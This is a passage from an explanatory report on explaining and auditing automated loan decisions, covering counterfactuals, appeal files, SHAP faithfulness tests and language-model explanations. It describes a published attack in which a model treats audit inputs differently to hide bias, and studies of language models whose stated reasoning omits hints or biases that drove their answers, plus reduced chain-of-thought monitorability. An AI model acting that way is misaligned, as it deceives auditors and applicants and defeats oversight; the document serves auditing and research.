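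Counterfactuals help most when the complaint is discrimination, an ethical ground that Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside. If an employer's model rejected a man but would have given him an interview had he been white, he can object to its dependence on race without showing that it misjudged his ability. He can do so even if a smaller change, such as an extra year of experience, would also have got him the interview.

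A counterfactual that doesn't mention race can't show that the model is free of racial bias. In Wachter and colleagues' test on law students, the counterfactuals included a change of race only for Black students, although the same network assessed everyone. Changing one feature at a time can also miss bias. Huang and Grote point out that a woman who isn't white might get an interview only if she were both white and a man. Even five such features give 31 combinations to check.

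Counterfactuals can also help people decide what evidence to submit. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan who learns that a model rates him as likely to suffer from chronic fatigue, and that the rating would change if he ate meat. The model has presumably learned a link between vegan diets and a lack of iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. Once he knows that his diet determined the result, he can submit his diagnosis, which in Freiesleben and colleagues' terms is evidence the model ignored, and explain why the usual pattern doesn't apply to him.

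Both papers recommend showing people their records so that they can find wrong data. Even a true counterfactual about income would not reveal that the lender had the wrong figure for the applicant's debt. A lender that chooses which counterfactuals to send can also leave out awkward ones. Huang and Grote would therefore let people choose their own questions, up to a limit, and provide caseworkers to help them. The limit makes it harder to copy the model or extract other people's data, but someone without good advice may waste her questions. Caseworkers cost more than an automatic letter, and the expense is easier to justify for a mortgage or a job than for a small purchase on credit.

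### What an appeal file should contain

These proposals suggest what the lender and the applicant should show the person reviewing her case. The entries below use the black-box model and invented results.

| Item in the file | For the loan refusal | What the reviewer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data, with sources and dates | Income 30, debt 12, one missed payment | Whether the facts are right |
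| Record of the decision | Model version, score of 34, threshold of 60, no human involved | What happened, and how to rerun it |
| Answers to questions she chose | Debt of 5: 60 points. No missed payment: 56 points | Whether a correction would change the result |
| Tests of forbidden features | Results with different values, alone and combined | Whether the decision depended on them |
| Results from equally good models | 7 of 20 approve her, with a note on how the lender drew them | How much the refusal depends on the choice of model |
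| Evidence the model did not use | Bank statement showing savings of 20,000 | Whether there is more to her case than the model considered |

The lender has to supply most of this, because the applicant can't obtain it herself. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU data protection law may already entitle her to it, including the comparison between models. If a software company supplies the model, the lender will need the company's help with that comparison and should arrange for it in the contract. For a small loan, the lender could run the other models only if someone appeals, provided it has fixed the method for choosing them beforehand.

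The officer should first correct the data and rerun the original model, because the calculation about disagreement assumes that the data are right. If the applicant now passes, the lender can approve the loan without settling the harder questions. Otherwise, the officer should consider the remaining evidence and write down an answer to each objection.

The reviewer also needs the power to override the score. Wachter and colleagues note that the GDPR does not specify what form a review takes, and that it could range from a fresh human decision to another fully automated one. If the lender reruns the same model, a bank statement showing savings can't change the result.

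If the refusal stands, the lender can still tell the applicant how to qualify next time. It should keep that advice separate from its answer to her appeal and make clear that she can follow it without conceding that the refusal was right. She may want to start paying off her debt while she challenges the refusal in court.

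## Checking that the explanation is true to the model

Advice on recourse and evidence for an appeal are useful only if they accurately describe what the lender's model does. Anyone can check the sum in a readable formula, but a lender using a black box has to test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the inputs, the settings or the model itself. The invented black-box model is a convenient test case because the reader knows about its joint penalty of 12 points for anyone who owes more than 10 and has missed a payment.

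### Changing the features that the explanation names

The most direct test is to change a feature identified as important in the explanation and watch the output. SHAP ranked the applicant's missed payment first (−16), then her debt (−14) and her income (−10). Giving her the reference person's values one at a time (no missed payments, a debt of 8, an income of 40) raises the output by 22, 20 and 10 points, so SHAP's order passes the test. An explanation that gave the most weight to her income would have failed.

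Changing features together reveals more than changing them only one at a time. Changing both the debt and the missed payment raises her score by 30 points, although the separate gains add up to 42. The lender can discover the joint penalty from this 12-point gap without seeing inside the model.

The tester has to record the score as well as the decision. None of the three single changes brings the applicant's score to 60, so a tester who recorded only "approved" or "refused" would conclude that no feature mattered.

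A common variant changes the features cumulatively, starting with the most important, and gives higher scores to explanations whose order moves the output fastest. This can give a correct explanation a lower score. Removing the missed payment also removes the joint penalty, so changing income next adds 10 points, while changing debt adds only 8. SHAP's order of missed payment, debt and income therefore scores lower than missed payment, income and debt, even though SHAP's values are correct.

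Changing features can also create unrealistic records, and the output may then change because the record is strange. One way to avoid this is to remove the features from the training data and retrain the model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, point out that this requires access to the model, which people who need explanations often lack. Retraining also produces a different model from the one that refused the applicant. If the lender removed income, the new model might rely on rent instead and be just as accurate, even though the original had depended heavily on income.

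### Repeating the explanation after small changes

A stability test explains a slightly different application and compares the results. The lender could lower the applicant's debt in steps and leave everything else alone:

| | Debt of 12 | Debt of 11 | Debt of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 34 | 36 | 50 |
| SHAP value for income | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| SHAP value for debt | −14 | −12 | −4 |
| SHAP value for the missed payment | −16 | −16 | −10 |

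At a debt of 10, the joint penalty disappears. The value for debt changes from −14 to −4, and the value for the missed payment changes from −16 to −10, although her payment record is the same. SHAP's values are correct in every column. The instability comes from the model, and the lender can tell from it that her explanation doesn't apply even to someone who owes 2,000 euros less.

The size of the steps matters, because a lender that stopped at a debt of 11 would have found nothing unusual. A stable explanation can also be false. If the lender blamed every refusal on missed payments, its explanation would never change, so it would pass the test even for refusals that had other causes.

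The lender can also retrain the model and check whether the explanation stays the same. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found unstable SHAP rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. Correlation between features causes this instability. Income and the debt-to-income ratio carry much of the same information, so chance can determine which of them a model relies on more. If the lender trains the model 20 times on the same data, SHAP can rank income first in about half of the runs and the ratio first in the rest.

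Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking can order all such features, match every model and stay the same after retraining. If two equally good models rank income and the ratio in opposite orders, any fixed order contradicts one of them. They propose averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 models and reporting a tie where the features are interchangeable.

A refusal letter has to explain the particular model used to refuse the applicant, so it should not be based on the average, even though the average is a good guide to what the data support. The lender can keep the results from the other models to show, in an appeal, how much the stated reason depended on chance.

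### Comparing methods and settings

If two methods give different reasons for the same refusal, the lender has to find out why. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. The data scientists cared whether the methods agreed on the top features, the order of those features and the direction in which each one pushed the result. They mostly ignored differences in the numbers, because LIME's weights and SHAP's shares measure different things.

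Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measurements. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only the shared features that hold the same position in both. In the loan case, the top two features are the missed payment and debt, in that order, when the reference person has a clean record, and debt and income when the reference person has also missed a payment. Feature agreement is therefore 0.5 and rank agreement is 0, although the method, the model and the applicant are the same.

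The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. On a neural network trained with seven features from the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave rankings of the features that ran in opposite directions for some defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on German credit data with 20 features. For a program that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs when both scored whole regions of the image, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings.

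Disagreement between methods doesn't show which one is wrong, or whether any of them is. On the COMPAS data, simple gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input. Integrated gradients agreed with a method that multiplies each gradient by the input value. Agreement between these two groups was poor. That makes sense, because the first group measures how the output responds to a small change and the second measures contributions relative to a baseline. The lender should check that both methods address the same question and use the same reference data before treating a disagreement as a fault.

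When Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, about a third of the reasons they gave for choosing one concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky because an explanation is most valuable when it reveals something nobody expected, such as the pneumonia model's treatment of asthma. Of the 14 participants who had encountered conflicting explanations in their own work, 12 had either no way of resolving them or only personal rules of thumb.

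Agreement between explanation methods can also mislead. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, with developers able to adjust the amount of disagreement. A model trained this way may be simpler, but its explanations could also agree because the developer rewarded agreement. The lender therefore still needs to change the features and see how the model's output changes.

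### Randomising the model

A heat map of an image can look convincing without depending on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. This gradually erases what the network has learned, so a map that describes that learning should change.

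Maps from simple gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers. Maps from guided backpropagation, a gradient variant that discards negative signals as it works back through the network, stayed the same however many layers they randomised, as did maps that combined it with Grad-CAM.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. A network trained this way has not learned what distinguishes a nought from other digits. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the nought, as if its shape had been the reason for the answer.

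After the researchers randomised several blocks of a network, the bird was still visible in the integrated gradients map. But the map's correlation with the original fell to about zero once the comparison included whether each pixel counted for or against the label. Integrated gradients multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the bird's outline appears even when the gradients are meaningless. An edge detector, which involves no trained model, produced similar pictures. People therefore can't tell whether a heat map is faithful to the model by looking at it.

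The test's result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. Its earlier failure is still a good reason for caution on ordinary images, but it doesn't prove that the method ignores the model in every task.

Passing this test proves little by itself. SHAP values with all their signs reversed would still change whenever the model changed, so they would pass despite being wrong. The invented lender can't randomise a model it doesn't own, but it can run its explanation software on a dummy program that returns random scores. If missed payments still come out as the main reason for refusals, the explanations reflect something other than the model. The lender can also test the software on its old formula, for which it knows the right answer.

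### Models built to hide bias

A dishonest model owner can prepare for these checks. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how to build a biased model for which both methods produce harmless-looking explanations. The attack works because both methods feed a model artificial records, which often look unlike real ones. A lender's model could refuse real applicants because of their neighbourhood but apply a respectable formula to any record that looked artificial. LIME and SHAP would then describe the respectable formula. *SHLIME* (2025) attempts to defend both methods against this attack.

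Running several explanation methods gives little protection against a model that treats tests differently if the methods all rely on similar artificial records. A better test is for an auditor to take real applications, change one fact in each to a value common among similar people, and submit them through the usual channel. The model will then find it hard to distinguish them from real applications. The auditor also needs the decision logs to confirm that the version tested is the one used to refuse people.

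### What feature attributions leave open

Even with an honest owner and exact calculations, SHAP values may not answer the applicant's most practical question, which is whether changing something would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, that have two properties. The features' shares add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline average, and if the model has no interactions, each feature gets the share it would have alone.

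A model with one feature shows how the sign of a SHAP value can mislead:

Output = x² − x

Suppose a person has x = 1, and in the baseline group x averages 0 and x² averages 0.6. The person's output is 0 and the group's average is 0.6, so SHAP gives x a value of −0.6. Raising x from 1 to 1.1 would raise the output from 0 to 0.11, but most readers would take the negative value to mean that a higher x lowers the output. The value correctly describes how the person compares with the group, but it is useless as advice. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, in a simple family of such models, the sign points the wrong way between a quarter and half of the time.

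Their main theorem covers richer models, including typical neural networks. Suppose someone uses SHAP values to decide whether raising a feature helps or hurts the person being assessed. Her guaranteed success rate on models where it helps, plus her guaranteed success rate on models where it hurts, cannot exceed 100 percent. A coin toss achieves the same total, with 50 percent on each. The proof works because a sufficiently flexible model can combine any behaviour near the person being assessed with any SHAP value.

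A guarantee has to hold in the worst case, and a real lender's model may be far from that. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, training ten neural networks on each. They tested whether the explanations showed which way to change a feature to raise the model's output. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. This is strong evidence against using SHAP values to advise people on how to change a neural network's output. The evidence doesn't apply to simple weighted sums, for which SHAP values do give the right direction.

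Their remedy is to query the model directly, many times if necessary. The lender can run the applicant's case with debts from €11,000 down to €5,000, in steps of €1,000. The scores are 36, 50, 52, 54, 56, 58 and 60. From these seven trials, she can see that paying off debt raises her score, that the first €1,000 raises it most, and at what level of debt she would pass.

### When an explanation is informative

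Günther and colleagues define precisely when an explanation narrows down how a model could treat other cases. The applicant could list every model the lender might be using, given what she knows, and keep those that would give her 34 points. After receiving an explanation, she could cross out the models that don't fit it. The explanation is informative if the remaining models allow fewer possible patterns of scores than before for some sample of other applications. If it rules out no patterns, she has learned nothing about how the model treats anyone else, or how it would treat her with different figures.

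By this standard, a faithful explanation can be worthless. "You scored 34 because the model gave you 34" is true but rules out no model. Ruling out a few models isn't enough either. The gradient of a decision tree is almost always zero, because its output changes only at its thresholds. The applicant learns from a zero gradient only that no threshold passes exactly through her data. Crossing a threshold one cent away could still change her score greatly.

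The results depend on what people know about the model beforehand:

| Explanation | Not informative if people know only that the model is | Informative if they also know |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | A smooth function | Limits on how steep it is and how fast its slope changes |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A limit on the tree's depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | A limit on the tree's depth |
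| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | A decision tree of any depth, or a smooth function | A limit on the tree's depth |

An anchor without exceptions is informative even for very deep trees, because everyone who fits the rule gets the same decision. A counterfactual is also informative for complex models if it is guaranteed to be the nearest one, because any smaller change would still lead to a refusal. Most software searches for a close counterfactual but does not guarantee that it is the closest. The lender's grid of 403 trial applications comes closer to guaranteeing this, but only for changes in whole thousands of euros.

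SHAP can fail even on additive models, where its values match the height of each feature's curve relative to the average. If a curve can have any number of steps, its height at a debt of 12 reveals nothing about its height at 11.9. SHAP values alone may not be enough to explain even a readable model, so the lender should show the curve.

Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of gradients, SHAP values, ordinary counterfactuals or non-overlapping imperfect anchors can remain uninformative for the complex models in the table, because a sufficiently flexible model can match each explanation by changing its behaviour in a tiny region.

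The first version of this work, from 2025, defined informativeness by how well the remaining models could fit random labels. The November 2026 revision replaced that with the test of possible predictions. The new definition is easier to satisfy, so the finding that an explanation fails it is now stronger.

The theorems concern what a recipient can rule out with certainty. They don't show that these explanations are false, or that real lenders use highly irregular models. If a recipient has good reason to think the lender's model is fairly smooth, a SHAP value may still be reasonable evidence. The paper leaves such arguments from probability to future work. An explanation can also count as informative without being useful, because it only has to rule out some behaviour in a tiny region. The results cover only tabular data, so they don't settle anything about text or language models.

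### Explanation cards

If knowing more about the model makes an explanation informative, the provider can supply that knowledge with the explanation. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, propose a card that accompanies each explanation and states which conclusions the explanation supports. The provider has to check this, so the applicant doesn't have to guess.

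Their loan example uses a decision tree trained on the South German Credit dataset. The model refuses an applicant who has no savings, and the counterfactual is to open a savings account with 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, any larger amount would also work, provided that the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or more dependants might. The card also gives the same advice for similar applicants under 26.5 years old who have no checking account and too little in savings.

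The warning about the checking account is useful because someone might easily open both accounts in one visit to the bank. It also reveals an odd feature of the model, which the applicant could question in an appeal. The card includes no reason why the account should matter.

A card for the invented applicant would show a different weakness, which is that the advice leaves no margin. With a debt of 5 she scores exactly 60, so a debt of 5.1 would bring another refusal. A target of 4 would give her 62 points, and she would still be approved if her income fell to 28. The card should also include a warning that another missed payment would lower her score by 10 points, enough for a refusal even with a debt of 4.

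The card for doctors explains a model that predicts heart disease. Suppose a 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age. A doctor can't safely infer that similar patients have similar values, or that the predicted risk would rise if the patient were older, even when older patients have higher values. In one case, the SHAP values rose with age among similar patients, but the model's prediction for the patient fell when the researchers raised only the patient's age. A plot for age alone doesn't show that the values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, can also change with age.

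To check this, the software takes the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data and varies the age of each. It then draws the largest and smallest changes in the prediction as two dotted lines around the SHAP values. If the lines are close together, the plot is a fair guide to the effect of age among such patients, but if they are far apart, the doctor should not use it that way. The lender's model would produce widely spaced lines for debt, because cutting debt from 12 to 10 adds 16 points for the applicant but only 4 for someone with a clean payment record. The same cut improves the applicant's SHAP value for debt by 10.

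A card's reliability depends on how well the provider can establish its claims. Günther and colleagues read the loan card's safe region directly from the branches of the decision tree. A lender that bought a black-box model would have to estimate the region from trial applications, and could miss an exception that falls between two of them. If the model is a small tree, showing people the tree may be simpler than giving them a card.

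Günther and colleagues have not tested the cards on applicants or doctors and leave user studies to future work. They cite an earlier study in which counterfactuals given as ranges were easier to understand, but that doesn't show that a whole card prevents misreadings. The heart-disease card is particularly hard to read because it has plots and dotted lines for every feature.

### When to withhold an explanation

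The lender should decide in advance which tests an explanation must pass before it goes into a letter. The law sets no numerical limits, so those below are suggestions. Each statement needs its own check, because a method that supports one claim can mislead about another.

| Proposed statement | Check on the model in use | Withhold it if | Result for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| "With a debt of 5 you would have passed" | Enter that debt, then lower debts and higher incomes | Any of these applications fails | All pass, so send it |
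| "Your missed payment cost you 16 points" | Remove the missed payment | The true change differs by more than 10 percent | The change is 22 points, so withhold it |
| "Your missed payment counted most against you" | Repeat with debt and income up to 20 percent higher or lower, using the same named comparison group | Another feature ties with it or overtakes it | Income ties with it at a debt of 10, so withhold it |

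The lender should also reject an explanation tool if it gives the same reasons for the dummy program's random scores or fails to find the features in a formula the lender wrote itself. It should repeat these checks whenever the software company changes the model.

A lender that withholds a statement still has a duty to explain, so it has to replace the statement with one that passes the check. For the missed payment, it can tell her that she would have scored 56 without it. That score comes from a single trial application and needs no attribution method.

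Sometimes no explanation will be both true to the model and useful to the applicant. If the model approved her at a debt of 5, refused her at 4 and approved her again at 3, the lender could report those results truthfully, but they wouldn't help her plan or understand the refusal. The lender should then set the score aside and have a loan officer decide the application on its merits, with reasons the officer can defend. If this happens often, the lender needs a different model.

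## Explaining decisions made with language models

Unlike a scoring model, a language model can write an account of its own decision in ordinary sentences. It is a neural network that has learned to produce text from enormous amounts of human writing, so its account will usually sound like something a loan officer might say. But the account is just another output of the model, so the lender has to test it before relying on it.

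### What each use requires

A language model can make or recommend a decision. Suppose a lender gives a model an applicant's file and its lending policy, and the model replies, "Refuse. Her debt is high for her income." An explanation has to cover everything the model received, including the lender's instructions, and establish which parts changed the result. The model's weights aren't readable, so this takes experiments.

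A language model can also write the letter after a different model has decided. If the black box gives the applicant 34 points and a language model turns her SHAP values into prose, the reasons for the refusal are still the black box's. The explanation has to be true to the scoring model, and the lender has to check that the language model didn't distort the explanation.

The lender could also use an agent, a language model that works through many steps and chooses its own searches and tools. An agent might read the applicant's bank statements, look up her employer and search the web before recommending a refusal. The explanation has to cover how the agent gathered its information as well as what it concluded. If the agent never opened the statement showing savings of 20,000 euros, that omission may matter more than any reason it gives.

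### Hints that models used but didn't mention

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives a basic reason to doubt a model's explanation of its own answer. The model generates the explanation by the same process as the answer, without information about how that process worked, so it can produce a coherent justification for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. In the ISO/IEC specification's terms, the model may supply a justification when the applicant needs the rationale.

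Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by adding a hint to the prompt. If the model changes its answer when the hint is present, they know the hint influenced it and can check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin, Michael and colleagues added text that suggested a particular answer. The models' answers shifted significantly, but their chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning they wrote before answering, did not mention the suggestion.

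In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. The models disclosed the hints they had used in only 1 to 20 percent of cases, according to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026).

Disclosure still varied widely between models in tests published in 2026. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues gave 100 medical exam questions to three leading models of 2025, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a hint in the prompt named a wrong option, the models chose it in 74, 80 and 85 percent of cases, respectively. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other two almost never did.

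Many reasoning models produce a working text and a separate final answer, and a lender that deletes the working text loses evidence of what influenced the decision. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 models with downloadable weights had followed a misleading hint. In more than half of these cases, the final answer did not acknowledge the hint's influence. In 11.8 percent, neither text did. Some providers are reluctant to release the working text because competitors could train their own models on it.

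These rates are inexact because they depend on the grader. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automatic grader rated 69.7 percent of the outputs faithful and another rated 82.6 percent. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to consider an option and find a sound argument for it. This is a fair objection to counting every omission as a false explanation, but a loan applicant would still want to know about a stray remark in her file if she would have got the loan without it.

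Newer models don't necessarily give more reliable accounts. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) notes OpenAI's report of "a substantial decrease" in how well overseers can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its written reasoning. The model can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind considers its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning remains legible.

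### Stated reasons in lending, hiring and medicine

Planted hints are artificial, so studies of realistic decisions are better evidence of what might happen to an applicant. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built a program that proposes facts that might influence a model, adds or removes each one across many applications, and compares the decisions. The program flags a fact if it shifts the decisions and the model cites it in at most 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

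In one test, two loan applications had identical finances and differed only in a sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one applicant, citing his debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying his creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Either explanation would have looked reasonable by itself. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of responses where the decision changed. The program that edits the applications can find only the influences it proposes, and its edits sometimes change more than the intended fact.

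A model can also give reasons it has no evidence for. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small language models on two versions of each of 8,373 US mortgage applications that lenders had refused. One version kept the applicant's real neighbourhood, which had a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population, and the other used a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar relative income. The models chose their reasons from nine standard codes.

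The applications contained no credit history, but one finance-trained model still cited it as a reason for refusal. Among applications from majority-Black neighbourhoods in Georgia that the model refused in both versions, it cited credit history for 52.6 percent with the real neighbourhood and 45.9 percent with a white one substituted. Another model refused the two versions at almost the same rate overall, but its reasons differed. Among applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York that it refused both times, it gave the reason "other" for 51.3 percent of the originals and 7.7 percent of the white versions. An audit of refusal rates alone would have missed this difference, and an applicant given the reason "other" has no specific reason to contest.

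Instructions to be fair didn't reliably help, and they often widened the gap in the use of "other". Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood because the applications were sparse. Larger models may also behave differently.

The wording of a reason can also mislead an auditor. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five older models résumés with identical work records but different signs of identity. The models described women in warmer terms, but largely because the researchers had put warmer words into the women's résumés. The salary estimates were stronger evidence of bias, because a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models tested as ordinary recruiters when the descriptive words were held constant.

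When the details of a medical case change, a language model's written reasoning may not reflect the change. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed a question about preventing "acute" mountain sickness to one about "chronic" mountain sickness. One model still reasoned about the acute form and named the same drug. In 72.9 percent of such edits across 14 mostly small models, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the change.

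Two clinicians judged that the original answer remained defensible after 98.5 percent of the edits they reviewed, so keeping the answer was rarely a mistake. But a doctor might wrongly take the reasoning as proof that the model had considered the new detail.

Afolabi and colleagues also blanked out individual reasoning steps, which changed the answer for only about 10 percent of the steps. This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness, because a model may be able to reach the same answer in another way.

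### Rerunning the case

The lender's most useful check is to change one fact in the file and run the model again. To test whether the applicant's debt caused the refusal, it can change the debt figure from 12 to 5 everywhere it appears. If it changes the form but leaves an old bank letter showing 12, the result may change because of the contradiction rather than the lower debt.

Language models can also give different answers to the same request, so one rerun isn't enough. Suppose the model refuses the applicant in 70 percent of runs whether or not she has missed a payment. If the lender runs each version once, the two decisions will differ 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) by chance. The lender should run each version at least 20 times. If the model refuses her in 14 of 20 runs with the missed payment and 5 of 20 without it, the missed payment probably matters. Her original result also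 depended partly on chance, since 6 of the 20 runs with the missed payment didn't end in refusal, and that is a good reason to have a person decide.

Researchers can compare the full set of reasons a model gives with the causes they find by testing it. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) checks whether the concepts that most affect a model's answers are the ones it mentions in its explanations. *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations* (2025) compares a model's own ranking of which features matter most with a ranking of how much it relies on each. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

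Another test is whether the stated reason helps someone predict the model's other decisions. If the model refused the applicant because of her debt, a reader should be able to guess what it would do with a smaller one. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

Gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

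Mayne and colleagues tested how much explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, helped readers predict the models' decisions. The readers were other language models, and the test used 7,000 pairs of similar cases. The gain is the percentage by which an explanation reduces the readers' wrong predictions. If readers predict 75 of 100 decisions correctly without the explanation and 80 with it, wrong predictions fall from 25 to 20, a gain of 20 percent. The gains in the study ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanation helped more than one from a different model that had given the same answer, even if the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some usable knowledge of themselves and that *From Plausible to Actionable* is too pessimistic if it implies they have none.

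But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. A model's stated reason is therefore a useful clue for an investigator, but the lender should not put it in a refusal letter until a rerun has confirmed it.

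### Tracing what happens inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a concept, such as an applicant's race. They can then suppress the pattern and see whether the decision changes. Arcuschin and colleagues cite earlier work in which internal representations of demographic traits drove biased hiring decisions. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) compares the model's mortgage approvals and its confidence for applicants with Black and white names at each level of credit score. Measuring confidence can reveal an influence too small to change the decision.

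This research can support a limited claim about a single refusal. If suppressing the pattern for race turns the refusal into an approval, race probably contributed. The evidence is stronger if suppressing unrelated patterns doesn't have this effect, because any disturbance might change a borderline decision.

Interpretability research cannot yet provide a complete, verified list of the causes of one decision. It also cannot prove that race played no part, since the model may represent race in a way the researchers didn't look for. A lender that rents its model over the internet usually can't inspect the internals. Rerunning the case is more practical for the applicant's letter and produces results she can understand.

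### Turning SHAP values into a letter

A language model that only writes the letter has an easier task, because someone can compare its text with the scores it received. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reports that earlier work found lay readers understand such narratives better than raw SHAP values and prefer them. The researchers checked how accurately five language models described the three most important features for 400 people whom a scoring model had assessed unfavourably. The cases came from data on credit, jobs and education.

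| Language model | Correct values | Correct direction of influence | Correct order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

Each narrative covered three features, so GPT-4.1's 5.6 percent error rate for direction means that about 6 to 17 percent of its narratives contained at least one direction error, depending on how the errors clustered.

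Most errors of direction presented a factor in a person's favour as a reason against them. In the German credit data, having no checking account had helped some applicants, but GPT-4o mini never described this correctly. A reader would find its explanation more believable than the correct one. Because none of the three main features explained the bad result, two models also told students who had never failed a class that they had faced challenges in the past.

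Such errors can affect some groups more than others. In data on employees, having one to five years of experience counted in a person's favour, and GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had experience in that range, so the narratives correctly gave the direction of the most important feature for only 37 percent of women, compared with 70 percent of men. Hiding the employees' sex from the language model wouldn't have solved this, because the error came from the experience figure.

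Software can catch many of these mistakes. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a checker that extracts each claimed value, direction and rank, compares them with the SHAP table and sends corrections back to the writer. It can't verify everything, because language models also add assumptions that SHAP values neither confirm nor refute, such as a claim that a missed payment reflects poor planning (*How good is my story?*, 2024).

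A narrative can also pass the checker and still misdescribe the scoring model. The checker would accept a letter telling the applicant that their score would be 16 points higher without the missed payment, because that matches the SHAP value, although the real gain is 22. The lender should give the language model the results of trial applications instead of asking it to interpret SHAP values.

### When a true reason isn't enough

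A language model's explanation of a decision can give an unhelpful reason even when the decision was made by a readable rule. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family that US public housing rules exclude both because its assets exceed 100,000 dollars and because it owns a suitable home. A language model's explanation mentioned only the assets. If the family reduced them and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

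If several reasons are each enough for a refusal and have no feature in common, correcting only one of them cannot change the result. Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on rules for benefits and computer access. In 92 to 99 percent of refusals with several reasons, the leading commercial models named enough facts that changing them could change the result. Small open models did so in 23 to 70 percent. When there were four or more separate reasons, the commercial models averaged 84 percent.

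Asking for every applicable rule helped the weaker models considerably. Three small models did best when the researcher computed all the reasons and put them in the prompt. They then named enough facts in 95 percent of cases on average. This suggests that ordinary software should find the reasons and the language model should only word them.

How explanations are checked also matters. Arunkumar V asked three language models to grade explanations for correctness, and they gave high marks to between 84 and 89 percent, including many that people could have followed and still been refused. A strong grader was much better at spotting those failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. The invented lender doesn't need a grader, because running the proposed change through its rule shows definitively whether the change would work.

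### Facts, sources and logs

The lender can avoid some of these problems by using Leonelli's division of labour, in which the language model only extracts the facts and a readable model makes the decision. If the readable model is the original formula, the applicant's sum is again the explanation.

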